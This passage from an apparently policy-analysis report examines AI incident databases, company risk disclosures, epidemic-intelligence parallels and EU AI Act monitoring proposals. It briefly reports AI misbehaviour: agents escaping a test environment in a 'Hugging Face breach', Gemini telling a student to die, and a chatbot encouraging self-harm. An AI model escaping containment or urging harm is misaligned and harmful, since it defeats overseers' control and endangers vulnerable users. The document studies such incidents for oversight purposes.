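The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. An LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned each incident and each warning about AI to one of the 24 subdomains in MIT's taxonomy. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event, so they could check whether either set of filings mentioned that type of risk.

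For example, in November 2024, Google's Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned this type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after, so the researchers classed the incident as "missed".

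| Kind of harm | Incidents | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as false information and security flaws | 796 | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxic content that demeans groups | 203 | 60% |
| Harm to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power | 169 | 98% |
| All incidents, including other kinds | 1,901 | 50% |

Companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). Even when a filing already mentioned the relevant type of risk, the company usually left the passage unchanged or revised it only in general terms.

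Filings missed 68% of the incidents in 2022 but 26% in the first half of 2026. This improvement may reflect how companies write more than how well they understand their risks. Allmendinger and colleagues count a match if a filing mentions the right type of risk, so a company that lists every risk it can think of will match nearly any incident. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

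The researchers tested for this by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the risk beforehand for 54% of system failures, close to the actual 62%. For harm to society, the chance figure was 29% and the actual figure was 1%. The study is therefore weak evidence that companies foresee their technical failures, and much stronger evidence that they leave harm to society out of their disclosures.

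That isn't necessarily illegal, since harm to the public may cost investors nothing. The study also excludes private companies, and OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The overall figure of 50% depends on the mix of incidents that journalists report, so it would rise if they wrote more about disinformation. The percentages within each kind of harm depend less on that mix.

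Companies have a financial reason to consult incident databases when they write risk disclosures. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. It is less clear whether disclosure makes anyone safer. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after its 2023 accident, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition after a $650 million privacy settlement, but the researchers attribute such changes to regulators, courts and the press.

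### Alerts, priorities and penalties

An official might use incident data to notice a new problem, decide which problems matter most, or penalise a company. A database that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

Alerts have to be fast, but they can be useful even if many are wrong. AIM adds about 30 entries a day, which an official could check in two and a half hours at five minutes each, so it would hardly matter if half were irrelevant. AIID is less suitable because its editors may take months to add a case. Following up the alerts would take far more time than reading them. If five entries a day each needed two days of further work, that would occupy at least ten people. The EU unit that enforces the rules on the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web.

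A list of priorities can be compiled more slowly, but it needs sound comparisons between harms. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people at government safety institutes, companies, universities and civil society groups, who consistently wanted to know which harms were becoming more frequent or severe. Raw counts are a poor guide to these trends. Scams were AIID's largest category in the spring of 2026 partly because an editor had searched Balkan news, so a consumer agency that used that ranking to set priorities would partly have been following one person's research. The agency would do better to ask a narrow question about each harm and estimate exposure separately.

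Journalists also make claims about how widespread a harm is. The Guardian, for example, presented AIID's blog post on deepfake fraud as a "study". Abraham and colleagues, who include AIID's founder, see this as a sign of how much the public wants such judgments, and of the responsibility that comes with making them. AIID's records can show that many such scams exist and how they work, but not how common they are, because nobody knows what share of them the editors find.

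A penalty requires verified facts about one case. If a quarter of a monitor's entries are wrong, an official who reads them all loses some time, but one who issued fines based on them would punish the wrong company one time in four. AIM doesn't verify what articles claim, and AIID records allegations. News reports also rarely include enough detail. After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed what officials would still need to find out, such as how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Only OpenAI could answer most of these questions.

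Official use of the public databases seems limited so far. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool among the AI Office's new sources, but no news feed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum in November on recent technological developments, including incidents. Researchers use the databases much more, and they increasingly use MIT's subdomains as a shared vocabulary.

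### How epidemic intelligence checks rumours

Public health agencies have used news as an early warning for decades. ProMED, a moderated email service, has circulated reports of outbreaks since 1994. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) began scanning world news automatically a few years later. The World Health Organization (WHO) now uses the Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) platform, which gathers articles for analysts to read.

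WHO officials David Heymann and Guénaël Rodier reported in 2001 that the WHO had verified 578 outbreaks in about three years, and that GPHIN had picked up 56% of them first. That figure includes only confirmed outbreaks, so it doesn't show how many of GPHIN's alerts were false. GPHIN could still be useful with many false alarms because analysts and then the WHO checked its alerts before anyone acted.

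In November 2002, GPHIN found reports of a flu outbreak in southern China. The WHO asked China about the reports in December but had no power to insist on an answer. China officially reported the disease, later named SARS, in February 2003. Countries then revised the International Health Regulations, and since 2007 the WHO has been able to act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them. The government must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours.

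The new rules were in force when ProMED posted a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan at the end of December 2019. EIOS picked up the report, and the WHO asked China for information on 1 January. China was late in responding, but it provided some information on 3 January, within days rather than months.

AI monitoring has software like GPHIN's but lacks the verification that follows it. AIM collects and labels articles every day, but nobody is responsible for asking the company named in an entry whether the story is true. Sidhu and colleagues identify two related gaps. There is no standard way to sort AI incidents by urgency, so two organisations may treat the same report differently. There is also no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, which other dangerous industries routinely study.

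The AI Office has some of the powers it would need to follow up news stories about AI harms. Under the amended Act, it can request information about the systems it supervises on its own initiative, before it opens a formal investigation. It could write to a company about a news story, much as the WHO writes to a government. The company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if it replies with false information. The AI Office can also make a formal demand. Its remit covers only general-purpose models, systems that a company builds on its own model, and systems within very large platforms and search engines. National authorities would have to request information about most other systems.

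### Proposals for connecting the two

One proposal is to record every incident in the same format. The OECD has published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, and the European Commission wants its own guidance on Article 73 to align with that framework and with AIM. This would make it easier to tell whether a legal report and a news story describe the same event. For now, the forms differ a lot:

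| Topic | European Commission | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Database ID, serial number, software version | How people use it, its autonomy, other systems involved |
| The cause | "What went wrong with the system?" | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error |
| People affected | Users | Wider groups, such as children and trade unions |

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's form also asks for an "end date" without defining it. This could mean the date the company fixed the system or the date the harm stopped. Journalists will rarely know a serial number, so a shared format would help most with basic facts such as the product, the place and the date.

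The OECD also plans to let people submit incidents to AIM. This could add harms that journalists ignore, but it would make AIM easier to manipulate. A company could submit every failure by a rival, and campaigners could submit the same case many times. AIID has editors to catch this, but AIM would need either staff or an LLM that people can't easily fool.

Open submissions also increase the risk of defamation. A false entry could damage a small company or accuse a named person of fraud, and readers would probably trust it more on an official site than on a blog. AIM already lists a murder case in which the defendant had consulted ChatGPT. An official monitor could reduce the harm by leaving out private individuals' names, labelling unverified claims and giving companies a chance to respond. These steps take work, and waiting for responses would delay alerts, so it may be better to keep early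 alerts within government and publish only what officials have checked.

A larger step would be a public body that reads the news, receives the legal reports and complaints, and matches them with one another. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no EU body has a mandate to combine even the legal reports. Arnold and Llerena want American states to share what they learn with the federal government and allies, and note that the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement.

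The main objection to a law requiring companies to report every near miss is that they would have to write far more reports and officials would have to read them. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a short notice first and the details later, or report less urgent incidents periodically. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. That would protect companies that look for problems, but nobody could match an anonymous total with news stories, so adding the two together would count some incidents twice.

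Privacy also makes these harms difficult to investigate. An investigator needs the conversation to find out why a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves, but that conversation may be very private. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes identify people from the rest of the data. A monitoring body could leave the conversation logs with the company and request them only in serious cases. The AI Office can already order companies to preserve such data.

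Abraham and colleagues propose expert panels that would declare whether a harm is rare, spreading or established. This would require fewer new institutions, because the EU already has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" using information they have gathered themselves, apparently including data from AIM or AIID. However, an alert must concern a general-purpose model, so the panel couldn't use one to declare that robotaxi crashes were increasing.

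Companies will adapt to a monitoring system, whoever runs it. After American regulators issued guidance on cybersecurity disclosures in 2011, companies began to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the disclosures became less useful for predicting breaches, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. Incident counts could create a worse incentive by discouraging disclosure. Most of the public documents behind METR's list of agent incidents are Anthropic's own reports, so a regulator who ranked companies by that list would penalise Anthropic for publishing them. To avoid this, regulators could count incidents that a company discloses promptly separately from those that outsiders uncover, and treat only the latter as a sign that the company is hiding something.
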